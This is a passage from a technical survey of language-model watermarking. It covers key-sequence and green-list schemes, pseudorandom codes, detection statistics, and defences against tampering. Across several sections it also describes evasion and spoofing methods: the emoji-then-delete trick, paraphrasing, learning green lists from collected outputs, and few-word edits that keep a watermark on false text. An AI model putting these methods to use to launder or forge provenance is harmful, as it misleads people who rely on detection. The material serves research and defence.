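Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which continued passages from news articles. They generated 500 texts for each setting, used a key of 256 elements and treated each text as a single block. Their main measure was the median p-value, so when they report detection at p ≤ 0.01, at least half of the texts reached that level.

Gumbel-max needed only a third to a half as many tokens as the inverse transform to reach a similar median. Lengthening the key from 64 to 4,096 elements did little harm to detection. Gumbel-max needed 4 to 8 more tokens for roughly the same result, and the inverse transform needed 10 to 20 more.

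As mentioned earlier, Gumbel-max with skips detected the watermark at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. Skips made little difference when tokens were only replaced, but a large one after insertions and deletions.

Replacing 40% of the tokens with random ones turns the text into nonsense, which a real editor wouldn't do. Yet these edits damage the watermark less than ordinary editing would, because they fall at random. Translating the text into another language and back is more realistic. In one example, the detector returned p ≤ 0.0002, about the lowest value it could report, for the first 50 tokens of a passage translated into French and back.

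The scheme did much worse on the instruction-following Alpaca-7B. The researchers gave it 200 instructions, limited responses to 200 tokens, and computed p-values with 500 fresh keys. The median response was around 100 tokens long, and only about 25% of responses had a p-value of 0.01 or less. Translating the responses into French or Russian and back weakened detection further.

The cause was the predictability of Alpaca's responses, whose watermark potential (1 minus the average probability of their tokens) was only 0.28. P-values were generally close to zero once a response's length times its potential exceeded about 60. At a potential of 0.28, that takes about 214 tokens, more than the experiment allowed. A rival watermark that makes certain words more likely did better on Alpaca, largely because it made the responses less predictable, but it also changed the model's distribution.

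All three models date from 2022 or 2023 and are small by current standards. Later studies used newer models and compared the scheme with watermarks that compute each random number from the preceding words. *MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tokens a detector needs to find a watermark in half of the outputs at a 2% false positive rate. On Llama 2 7B-chat, the detector needed 20 to 200 more tokens for fixed key sequences than for numbers computed from the text, depending on the temperature.

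Piet and colleagues recommend a key of only four elements, since longer keys made detection harder without improving the quality ratings. But another language model rated one reply at a time, so the ratings would not show whether replies to the same prompt were repetitive. With four elements and random shifts, a prompt has at most four different replies. Computer code needed longer keys. Among the watermarks that didn't affect Llama 3's results on a set of programming problems, the most efficient was detectable in only 28% of the programs.

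*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) compared the key sequence with Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and more than 5,000 prompts. The table shows how often a watermarked text scored higher than an unwatermarked one, where 50% is chance.

| Watermark | Unaltered | 10% of tokens replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sequence of 256 elements | 87.8% | 87.2% | 75.9% |
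| Numbers computed from preceding words | 97.9% | 94.8% | 58.8% |

The key sequence scored lower before any edits, but its score barely fell when tokens changed, and it handled paraphrasing best of the methods compared. It would still rarely be useful against a paraphraser in practice. When Bahri and Wieting considered only false positive rates up to 1%, it scored 53.2 on paraphrased text, where 50 is again chance.

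Another test measured variety indirectly. A judge model picked the best of three replies and compared it with the generating model's single most probable reply. Replies made with the key sequence won 67.3% of these comparisons, about the same as ordinary sampling at 65.3%. Replies with Aaronson's watermark won 45.3%, the same as when the judge had only one reply, because that method gives the same reply each time.

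### What the proofs guarantee

Kuditipudi and colleagues also prove limits on how often a fresh key fits a watermarked text at least as well as the real one. For the inverse transform and an unedited text of k tokens with watermark potential a, this probability is at most

2n · exp(−k · C₀² · a² / 2)

The factor n accounts for the search over starting positions, and C₀ is about 1/12, the variance of a uniform random number. With n = 256 and a = 0.5, the bound is 512 · exp(−k/1152), which falls to 0.01 only at about k = 12,500 tokens. In the best experiment, detection needed only 35 tokens and still worked after heavy editing.

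Much of this gap comes from comparing different sampling methods. The best experiment used Gumbel-max, which has a bound of its own:

2n · exp(−k · a² / 8)

With the same n and a, the bound reaches 0.01 at about 347 tokens. At the average potentials the researchers measured, it takes about 190 tokens for OPT-1.3B (0.67) and 250 for LLaMA-7B (0.59). The bound therefore still overestimates the required length several times over, even though it covers only unedited text. The proofs also use slightly different costs from the experiments. For Gumbel-max, the proof uses −ln U, while the experiments use ln(1 − U) because it worked better in practice.

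The theory correctly predicts that longer texts help detection far more than longer keys hurt it, because the bound falls exponentially with text length k and rises only in proportion to key length n. But it overstates how much extra text a longer key requires. Going from 64 key elements to 4,096 adds about 133 tokens to the Gumbel-max bound, compared with 4 to 8 tokens in the experiments.

For insertions and deletions, the proof covers only the inverse transform and guarantees very little. With n = 256 and a potential of 0.5, the bound reaches 0.01 only for blocks of more than 23,000 tokens with fewer than one edit per 6,000 tokens. It also requires a very large penalty for skipping, though penalties below 1 worked much better in the experiments. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is not tight. The evidence that alignment survives editing therefore comes from experiments. The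 limit on false positives doesn't depend on these bounds, because it comes from the ranking of random keys.

### Faster detection and more variety

The probabilistic-automata scheme that Wang and Shang published in December 2025 aligns the text with much less computation. The 2023 detector fills a separate table for each starting position in the key. The new detector fills a single table with one column for every key element and sets the whole first row to zero, so an alignment can begin anywhere in the key without penalty. For a 256-token text and a key of 256 elements, this takes about 65,000 cells instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. The new detector also no longer requires a block and its stretch of key to have equal length, a restriction that could disrupt the alignment after insertions or deletions.

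The measured times closely match the cell counts. On a 256-token text, the new detector took 7.8 seconds. Wang and Shang's optimised version of the 2023 detector took 2,040 seconds, 261 times as long, and the original software took more than 13 hours.

The 7.8-second detection time is for d = 1, without the random jumps that add variety. With jumps to either of the next two key elements (d = 2), detection took 8.2 seconds, only slightly longer. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with texts of 4 to 20 tokens, d = 1 matched the 2023 scheme, while d = 2 gave slightly weaker p-values. After random edits to 50-token texts, d = 1 did slightly better than the 2023 scheme. But d = 1 has no more variety than the 2023 scheme, so a provider has to choose between the best detection and the extra variety. Wang and Shang did not test paraphrasing, and they have no tight formula for the p-values.

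In a document that mixes human and machine writing, the best-matching block shows that some passage probably came from the model, but not exactly where it begins and ends. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of test with random keys to look for the parts of a document that still depend on the key after editing. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) presents an algorithm called WISER that finds the boundaries of watermarked passages in time roughly proportional to the document's length. WISER was the fastest method in the paper's comparison, which used documents where one watermarked passage made up a sixth of the text.

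Faster alignment doesn't help with predictable text, the main problem in the Alpaca experiment. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by choosing two tokens at a time. The second token may have alternatives even when the first does not, and a watermark on the pair can use the uncertainty in both. If each token carries only a little uncertainty, the paper estimates that pairing raises the detection score by a factor of about √2. The model has to compute the probabilities of what could follow each likely first token, but can do this for all of them in one pass.

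An inserted or deleted token shifts the boundaries between pairs, so Chen and colleagues also use an alignment. At each token, their detector either accepts the pair that ends there or skips the token for a penalty. It doesn't search through a key sequence, so the number of steps grows only with the length of the text. As in the 2023 scheme, choosing an alignment also raises the scores of unrelated texts, and the researchers set the threshold by running the detector on unwatermarked text.

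On unedited 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pairing raised the detection rate of Google's SynthID from 50.3% to 73.2%, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

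## Seeds computed from nearby words, and the uses of fragility

Inserting a word shifts the rest of the text out of alignment with a fixed key sequence, because the sampler looks up each random number by position. If the sampler instead computes its random numbers from the few tokens before the one it is choosing, the numbers no longer depend on position. The detector can compute the same numbers from the published text and the secret key, so it needs neither the prompt nor a search for the best alignment. Choosing how many preceding tokens to use is difficult because a short window helps the watermark survive editing but also makes the random numbers repeat.

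### Random numbers from the preceding tokens

Aaronson gave the first public account of such a scheme in 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with an input to produce a number that looks random to outsiders but is always the same for that input. The input here is the window plus one candidate for the next token, so each candidate gets its own number U between 0 and 1. The sampler then chooses by Gumbel-max.

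In Sander and colleagues' version of the rule, the model chooses the token with the largest U^(1/p), where p is the token's probability and U is the number computed for it from the key and the window. Suppose the window is two tokens long and the text so far ends "on the". The key and these two words might give "table" 0.20, "shelf" 0.30 and "floor" 0.90, the same numbers as in the earlier example. The three results are 0.04, 0.018 and 0.59, so the next word is "floor". A detector will compute 0.90 for "floor" whenever it follows "on the", regardless of the earlier text.

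The detector adds up Ye's score, −ln(1 − U), over all the tokens. The score averages 1 per token in unrelated text and at least 1 + 0.645H in watermarked text, where H is the average entropy per token in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). For 200 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each, the expected total is at least 379 in watermarked text, while unrelated text averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14.

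Because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, Aaronson expected the watermark to survive a few inserted or deleted words or reordered sentences, but not a paraphrase by another AI. A working prototype needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says this was partly because the company feared losing customers to a competitor. SynthID also uses the preceding tokens, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the window length in its version.

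The Gumbel-max scheme is still competitive. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compared various watermarks added by having models rewrite existing texts. Gumbel-max outperformed more recent designs under a common sampling method that discards unlikely tokens.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, seed a random number generator with a hash of the preceding token. The generator divides the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. In the strict version, the sampler may choose only green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing which tokens are green will choose a red one about half the time.

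The detector recomputes the lists, counts the green tokens G among the text's T tokens, and converts the count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected value:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

With 16 tokens, all green, z is (16 − 8)/2 = 4. The researchers use 4 as their threshold, so 16 tokens are enough to detect the strict watermark. Under the normal distribution, that threshold has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The exact chance of 16 green tokens in a row is 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1.5 in 100,000.

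The strict rule damages predictable text. After "Barack", it forbids "Obama" half the time. A softer version adds a constant δ to the scores of all green tokens before the softmax. If "shelf" and "floor" are green and "table" is red, δ = 2 changes their probabilities from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. But with the same δ, a red token that starts at 0.99 stays at 0.93 or above, so the model can still write "Obama". Unlike the Gumbel-max scheme, the softer version is not distortion-free.

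In tests with OPT-1.3B and δ = 2, watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with an expected 100 in unrelated text, and 98.4% of the watermarked texts passed the threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised.

Very small error rates need an exact calculation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a text in which 28 of 36 tokens were green, when 9 were expected because the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary. They calculate the probability as 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The binomial formula gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still negligible but hundreds of times larger.

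The watermark tolerates a fair amount of editing. Suppose an attacker changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text that the strict version produced. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new one and the one after it, whose list has changed. An attacker who knew all the lists could create 400 red tokens, and z would still be 6.3. Without that knowledge, the attacker would create about 200, and z would be about 19.

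### Window length and editing

A token keeps its signal only if k consecutive tokens, including itself, are intact. At an edit rate of e, the signal survives with probability (1 − e)ᵏ, the same formula as for whole texts.

| Tokens that must be intact (k) | e = 1% | e = 5% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
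| 200 | 0.13 | 0.000035 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main scheme uses k = 2. The last row is the exact-match test on a 200-token text. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* applies the same rule to its edited test documents. With a window of three tokens, it counts a position as watermarked only if all four tokens in the block are unchanged.

Damaged tokens add noise to the score but no signal, so detection needs a longer text. If a fraction s of the tokens keep their signal, the z-score falls to about s times its original value, and restoring it takes about 1/s² times as many tokens. With 10% of the tokens edited, the text must be 1.5 times as long for k = 2, nearly 3 times for k = 5 and 68 times for k = 20.

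*WeaveMark* (2026) tested this with windows of two, three and four preceding tokens. Longer windows made detection much less reliable after scattered substitutions, insertions and deletions, but made little difference after summarisation. A likely reason is that a summary keeps or drops whole phrases.

Longer windows protect the key by increasing the number of tokens an attacker needs. Anyone who collects enough watermarked text can learn the green lists by counting which tokens tend to follow each context. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that learning all of the lists through a detection service takes Vʰ⁺¹ tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens in the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for h = 3. They suggest two or three preceding tokens as a compromise. Piet and colleagues recommend one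 to three, because longer windows did not improve text quality further in their tests.

A provider can also make a long window less fragile by seeding each list from only one token in it, the one with the lowest hash value. Changing another token in the window then usually leaves the seed unchanged. With a window of three tokens, Piet and colleagues found that this raised their measure of tamper resistance by a third but required a third more tokens for detection.

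A user can defeat almost any window by asking the model to put an emoji after every word, then deleting the emojis. The seed for each word was computed from text that included an emoji, but the detector computes it from text without one, so it gets the wrong random numbers throughout.

The scheme in Zhao and colleagues' 2023 paper on provable robustness is immune to this because it has no window and uses a single green list for every token (k = 1). Each edit therefore spoils at most one token instead of two, and the paper proves that the watermark is twice as robust as Kirchenbauer and colleagues' version. When ChatGPT paraphrased watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 87% of them with the single list and 57% with lists that depended on the preceding token.

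The disadvantage is that an outsider can learn a single list much more easily, by noticing which words the model overuses. The researchers suggest replacing the list from time to time and argue that attackers would struggle to exploit it without access to the original model.

### When short contexts repeat

With a two-token window, every "on the" in every reply produces the same random numbers. If those numbers favour "floor", the watermark pushes the model towards "floor" after every "on the".

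Repetition can cause false positives in human writing too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each distinct pair only once. A single green list is more prone to this error because any frequent word may be on it, so the detector needs a higher threshold for repetitive texts.

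Luck of this kind can affect many texts at once. A false positive rate is usually an average over all possible keys, but a provider may use one key for years. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, give the example of a deliberately bad detector that uses the key to divide the vocabulary into 100 groups and flags any text whose last token is in the first group. Averaged over keys, its false positive rate is at most 1%, but if the full stop is in the first group, it flags most human writing. *AutoMark* therefore also tests how often a randomly drawn key has an excessive false positive rate. The configurations of Aaronson's scheme and SynthID that it evaluates fail this test.

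Repeated contexts can trap the Gumbel-max sampler in a loop. If a phrase leads back to the same window and the probabilities are similar, the sampler picks the same continuation again. A common remedy is to watermark only the first occurrence of each context in a reply and use ordinary random numbers for repeats. This doesn't work across replies, because a provider that never reused a context would eventually have watermarked every common phrase once and would have to leave almost everything else unmarked.

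*SOLO* (2026) tries to reduce the overlap between several replies to one prompt. It watermarks each context in only one reply, which would leave too few watermarked tokens if the contexts were short phrases that all the replies share. *SOLO* therefore builds each context from the last two tokens and two earlier "anchors". One anchor is the token with the lowest hash value among the preceding 10 tokens, and the other is the token with the lowest hash value among the 20 before those. Compared with a plain four-token window, the anchors raised the watermarked share of tokens by 7 to 17 percentage points in all 26 combinations tested. Most edits don't touch an anchor, so looking further back makes the watermark only slightly more fragile.

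### TextSeal's second key

Aaronson's scheme gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. A longer window doesn't help, because two runs from the same prompt have the same window at every step.

To restore variety, Sander and colleagues gave TextSeal two keys. For each token, it picks one at random, choosing the second with probability α, normally 0.1. Two runs then pick the same key at any given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all of the first 20 steps with probability about 0.02. Once they pick different keys at a step where the model has more than one plausible next token, the replies can diverge.

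The detector doesn't know which key produced a token, so it computes the score under both and combines them:

s = (1 − α)s₁ + αs₂

One of the two scores is always noise, which weakens detection. The average signal per token falls to (1 − α)² + α² of its single-key value, and the variance of the noise falls by the same factor. The detector therefore needs about 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many tokens at α = 0.1, and twice as many at α = 0.5, where replies vary most.

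Two keys also suit speculative decoding. The small model's proposed tokens can use the first key, and the large model's corrections can use the second.

TextSeal gives more weight to tokens where the model had real alternatives. A small auxiliary model estimates from the text how much choice there was at each token. With Qwen3.5-27B and a window of three tokens, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·². Using the full 27-billion-parameter model for the estimates lowered it to 10⁻⁸·², but required 50 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.4.

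Since the random numbers don't depend on position, the detector can also search a document for watermarked passages. It found a single 400-token passage in a 12,000-token document, whereas a test on the whole document stopped working when the document reached about 4,000 tokens. Short answers are still hard to detect. In a multilingual test where answers averaged 150 tokens, the detector found 63.3% of them at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

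Readers rated the watermarked and ordinary answers about equal in quality. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, they called 79% ties, preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and preferred the ordinary one 620 times. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was also nearly unchanged, though the score on programming tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.2% at the lower of two temperatures. Many of the failed programs lacked only a standard library import. The researchers attribute the differences to normal variation between runs.

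### When a robust watermark vouches for altered text

A detector that tolerates edits can attribute a text to a model even after somebody has reversed its meaning. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, call this piggyback spoofing. In one example, Llama 2 7B wrote a short biography of Alan Turing with a green-list watermark. The z-score stayed at 5.98 after they changed his dates to 1950 and 1994, made him American, and replaced the field listed alongside mathematical biology with musicology.

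They then asked GPT-4 to make watermarked texts false or opposite in meaning by changing fewer than three words. About 94% of the results still passed the threshold of 4. They read 100 of these results and judged 92 to be fluent and wrong. In another test, they could insert offensive words amounting to more than 20% of a text's length, at the median, before the watermark disappeared. Making the watermark more robust can't solve this, since a detector that tolerates more edits lets an attacker change more words.

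*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) raises two reasonable objections to calling this spoofing: the line between an edited text and a forged one is unclear, and the attacker can only alter something the model was willing to write. The detector correctly identifies the model as the source of nearly all of the Turing biography, but that doesn't show that the model wrote the dates. A newspaper checking whether a chatbot made a defamatory statement needs to know whether the model wrote those few words, and a robust score cannot show this.

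An exact-match test can show that nobody has changed the dates or anything else, because the published text must match the regenerated one. Pang and colleagues therefore advise against using a robust watermark alone as proof of authenticity and suggest adding a fragile, signature-based one. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes signing one block of text and hiding the signature in the words of the next block, then develops signatures that tolerate some changes.

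### Cocktail: a robust and a fragile signal together

When an exact test fails, it can't show by itself whether the text is an edited output or something the model never wrote. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a scheme called Cocktail that separates the two cases by putting two signals into every token. The robust signal has a window of one preceding token. The fragile signal's window is the entire reply so far, so one edit gives the wrong random numbers for everything after it.

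Cocktail adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds, using a form of SynthID's method. Each round draws a random green list and adds up the green tokens' probabilities to get q. It then multiplies every green probability by 2 − q and every red one by 1 − q. Suppose "table", "shelf" and "floor" start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "shelf" and "floor" are green, q is 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The opposite list, with only "table" green, gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The two lists are equally likely, and their results average to the original probabilities. The same holds for every list and its opposite, so the method is distortion-free for each token.

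Some rounds take their list from the robust signal's key and window, and the others from the fragile signal's. The detector counts green hits separately for each signal and gives one of three answers:

| Robust score | Fragile score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Intact |
| High | Low | Tampered |
| Low | Any | No watermark |

In one example from Gemma-3-4B, changing nine of 200 words turned a cheerful article about tiki bars into a gloomy one. "Best swimsuit" became "worst swimsuit", for instance, and "happy" became "unhappy". The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, while the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

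The main experiments used two models and two sets of prompts, with 500 texts per combination. The table gives detection rates for Llama-3.2-1B on news prompts, at a 1% false positive rate. The ratios compare robust rounds with fragile ones. For watermarks with only one signal, the researchers treated an unusually low score as a sign of tampering.

| Watermark | Unaltered text attributed | Paraphrase attributed | Reversed sentiment flagged | Random substitutions flagged |
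|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single green list | 99.8% | 98.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Green list from preceding token | 100.0% | 86.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| SynthID | 100.0% | 91.2% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Cocktail, 1:1 | 99.9% | 82.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Cocktail, 4:1 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 97.2% | 89.5% |

Across all settings, Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of tampered texts, and no other watermark exceeded 23.1%. The single green list survived paraphrase best in all four settings, as its lack of a window would suggest. Lengthening the fragile signal's window from 40 to 200 characters raised the share of tampered texts that Cocktail flagged from 7% to 88%, as expected.

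These tests favour the fragile signal because they changed many words. When an editor replaces 5% of tokens at random, the first change comes after about 20 tokens on average, and almost all of the fragile signal is lost. But if someone changes one word ten tokens before the end of a 200-token text, about 95% of the fragile score remains, and the detector will usually report "Intact". Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which an exact-match test does not have, and suggest scoring the final part of a text separately.

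"Tampered" also covers innocent changes, such as a corrected spelling. The detector deliberately ignores some differences by computing both signals from a cleaned-up version of the text, without invisible characters, extra spaces, capital letters or lookalike letters from other alphabets. When 30% of eligible letters were replaced with lookalikes, attribution stayed at 100% with this cleanup but fell to 33.6% without it. However, the cleanup also makes the detector miss a change from "Polish" to "polish".

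The researchers compared Cocktail with Bileve, an earlier scheme that signs the first 44 tokens of a reply and hides the signature in the next 512. Bileve's signature check passed every time on the original tokens, but retokenisation made it fail on 91.1% of unmodified texts.

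## Seeds drawn from an error-correcting code

A watermark that computes its random numbers from the preceding tokens repeats those numbers whenever a phrase recurs. A longer window of tokens makes repeats rarer but the watermark easier to destroy. Christ and Gunn describe this conflict in a simplified scheme where each seed starts with ℓ random bits and a secret function computes every later bit from the ℓ bits before it. Repeats appear after about 2^(ℓ/2) seeds, and the detector tolerates only an error rate well below 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 20, an outsider would see repeats after about a thousand seeds, yet errors in 5% of the bits would be too many for the detector.

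A 2024 method called the pseudorandom code avoids this conflict. It draws a fresh seed for every reply, and the key holder can recognise the seed even after some of its bits have changed.

### Redundancy that looks random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A repetition code might write each bit three times, turning 010 into the encoded string, or codeword, 000111000. A majority vote within each group then corrects a single wrong bit. Such codewords would make poor seeds because anyone could see the pattern, so a pseudorandom code's redundancy has to be undetectable without the key.

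A pseudorandom code consists of three algorithms. One generates a key, Encode turns a message into a codeword, and Decode recovers the message from a possibly damaged codeword or reports that there is none. Robustness means that Decode succeeds on codewords with a specified kind of damage. Soundness means that Decode rejects any string fixed before the provider drew the key. Either guarantee may fail only with negligible probability, which falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the seed length n grows. Pseudorandomness means that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish a series of codewords from fresh random strings. A watermark only needs to convey that the text is watermarked, so Decode can output just yes or no.

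Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that any undetectable and robust watermark for a language model contains such a code. For example, a user could ask the model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". The replies would be two-symbol strings that look random to outsiders, but the detector would recognise them even after some changes.

### Secret parity checks

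Christ and Gunn build their code from parity checks. Each check is a set of positions in the seed whose bits must add up to an even number. If a check covers positions 2, 5, 7 and 11, a seed with 1, 0, 1 and 0 in those positions passes, because the sum is 2. If one of the four bits flips, the check fails, and if two flip, it passes again. A random string passes a given check half the time, so a single check provides little evidence, but a detector can count the results of many.

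To set up the code, the provider draws r random checks, each covering t of the seed's n positions, and keeps them secret. It then finds g strings that pass every check. Adding two of these strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, always gives another string that passes every check. Encode adds up a random selection of the strings, flips each bit with a small probability, and adds a fixed random string called the pad. In symbols, the seed is

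x = Gu ⊕ e ⊕ z

where the columns of G are the g strings, u is the random selection, e is the noise, z is the pad and ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition. The detector adds z again, which cancels it, and then counts how many checks pass.

The noise hides the structure of the seeds. Without it, every seed would be a combination of the same g strings plus the pad, and ordinary linear algebra would reveal this after slightly more than g seeds. Distinguishing the noisy seeds from random strings amounts to a standard cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise (LPN), which researchers believe is hard. The pad prevents false positives such as a string of zeros, which would otherwise pass every check under every key.

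In the public-key version of the code, the provider publishes G and z. Anyone can then make seeds, but only the holder of the secret checks can recognise them.

### Counting the checks

Suppose 10% of a seed's bits have flipped by the time the detector sees them. A check on four bits passes if none of them has flipped (probability 0.6561), if two have (0.0486) or if all four have (0.0001), which adds up to 0.7048. There is a shortcut for larger checks. Score each bit +1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it has flipped, so that the average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The product of the four scores is +1 when the check passes and −1 when it fails, and its average is 0.8⁴. The chance of passing is therefore (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 0.70. For checks on t bits and an error rate of q, it is

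P(pass) = (1 + (1 − 2q)ᵗ) / 2

Of 1,000 checks, about 705 should pass, compared with 500 for an unrelated text. The standard deviation for an unrelated text is 15.8, so the difference is about 13 standard deviations. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, which is reasonable because the provider draws each one separately and the pad prevents the errors from depending on them.

Under Christ and Gunn's formal rule, a text counts as watermarked if fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4))·r checks fail. With 1,000 checks, at least 678 must pass, which would happen for a watermarked text about 97% of the time in this example. A threshold of 600 would miss almost no watermarked texts and would still flag fewer than one in a billion unrelated texts.

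More errors or larger checks weaken the signal quickly. The table shows how many checks a detector needs to reach a difference of six standard deviations.

| Bits flipped | 4-bit checks that pass | 4-bit checks needed | 10-bit checks that pass | 10-bit checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.5% | 215 | 55.4% | 3,100 |
| 20% | 56.5% | 2,100 | 50.3% | 985,000 |
| 30% | 51.3% | 55,000 | 50.005% | 3.3 billion |

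The construction uses fewer checks than the seed has bits, so needing more checks also means needing a longer text.

Small checks are easier for an outsider to find. A seed of 1,000 bits has about 41 billion possible four-bit checks, and a computer could test each one against a collection of replies. Christ and Gunn therefore let the size of the checks grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. The checks grow slowly enough for detection to work at a constant error rate, but fast enough that no polynomial-time search can try every possible check. But Christ, Golowich and colleagues note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that a search taking about n^(log n) steps would still succeed, and that all earlier pseudorandom codes were open to such attacks.

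### Reading the seed from the text

The seed consists of bits, but a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. To connect the two, Christ and Gunn suggest either assigning each token in the vocabulary a random bit or writing each token's number in binary and generating that number one bit at a time.

In the running example with one bit per token, suppose "table" has bit 0 while "shelf" and "floor" have bit 1. Each bit value then has probability 0.5, so the token's bit always matches the seed's, as in the earlier model with only two tokens. If the seed bit is 1, ordinary randomness picks "shelf" 60% of the time and "floor" 40%. If "table" and "shelf" both have bit 0 instead, that bit value has probability 0.8, and the token's bit matches the seed's only 70% of the time.

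*Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the model gives bit 1 a probability of q, the match rate is 1 − |1/2 − q|. The rate is 60% at q = 0.9, 51% at q = 0.99 and 50% when the model is certain.

The detector reads the bits of the published tokens as a damaged copy of the seed. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024) explain in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* that the copy stays fairly close to the original if the model gives both values of many bits a substantial probability. If the model's output is predictable, the copy has errors even before anyone edits the text.

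When errors come from different sources, their values of 1 − 2q are multiplied together. If Encode flips 5% of the bits, the model's predictability another 10% and an editor another 10%, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, which gives a total error rate of 21%. About 555 of 1,000 four-bit checks would then pass, only 3.5 standard deviations above chance.

Writing a token in binary spreads its entropy over many digits, so each digit carries little. Chao and colleagues prove that if the binary digits have an average entropy of h bits, at least a fraction (1 − h)/2 of them will disagree with the seed. Christ, Golowich and colleagues put the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word. If each token carries one bit of entropy but takes 17 binary digits to write, h is 1/17 and at least 47% of the digits disagree. Even a check on three digits would then pass at most 50.01% of the time,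 and a detector would need nearly 900 million checks to reach six standard deviations.

### Guarantees for random edits

Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark is undetectable if at least one of two assumptions holds. One is that LPN remains hard even for an attacker with about 2^√n computing steps. The other is that polynomial-time attackers can solve neither LPN nor the planted XOR problem, which is to distinguish a random collection of strings from one that satisfies a hidden parity check. An early version of the paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for a range of sizes where it is not. A reviewer noticed the error, and the researchers repaired the proof by using smaller sizes.

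An assumption of this kind seems hard to avoid. Christ, Golowich and colleagues report two recent results showing that general-purpose tools such as public-key encryption, used as black boxes, are not enough to build a pseudorandom code.

Christ and Gunn can choose parameters so that the watermark survives random bit flips at any given rate below one half, provided the text has enough entropy. It also survives cropping if the remaining excerpt has enough entropy. With one bit per token, a random replacement token has the right bit half the time, so replacing 40% of the tokens flips about 20% of the bits. The theorem applies to sufficiently long texts but does not give the length needed in practice.

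An attacker may choose which bits to flip instead of flipping them at random. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the code still works against such an attacker, even one who has seen many codewords and has the public encoding key. The code again tolerates any error rate below one half, which is the best possible because flipping each bit with probability one half leaves a completely random string.

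Deletions are harder because they move the later bits out of position. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each bit of a codeword with a long random block in which that bit is the majority. The blocks still look random because an ordinary random block of 10,000 bits also has, on average, about 80 more of one value than the other. Random deletions shorten all the blocks by roughly the same proportion, so the detector divides the remaining bits into equal pieces and takes the majority in each. This majority matches the original bit more often than not, and the parity checks deal with the remaining errors.

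This defeats a variant of the emoji trick in which the user asks the model to insert emojis at random places and then removes them. Removing the emojis amounts to deleting random parts of the watermarked text. Christ and Gunn's watermark was the first undetectable one proven to withstand this attack.

The proof for deletions also assumes that the errors from the model's predictability behave like independent coin flips. Christ and Gunn interpret this to mean that the text has high entropy and few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra object that the assumption contradicts decades of linguistics, because earlier words strongly influence later ones. An attacker could also concentrate deletions in a few blocks, so that the detector's equal pieces no longer line up with the original blocks.

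### Insertions and deletions chosen by an attacker

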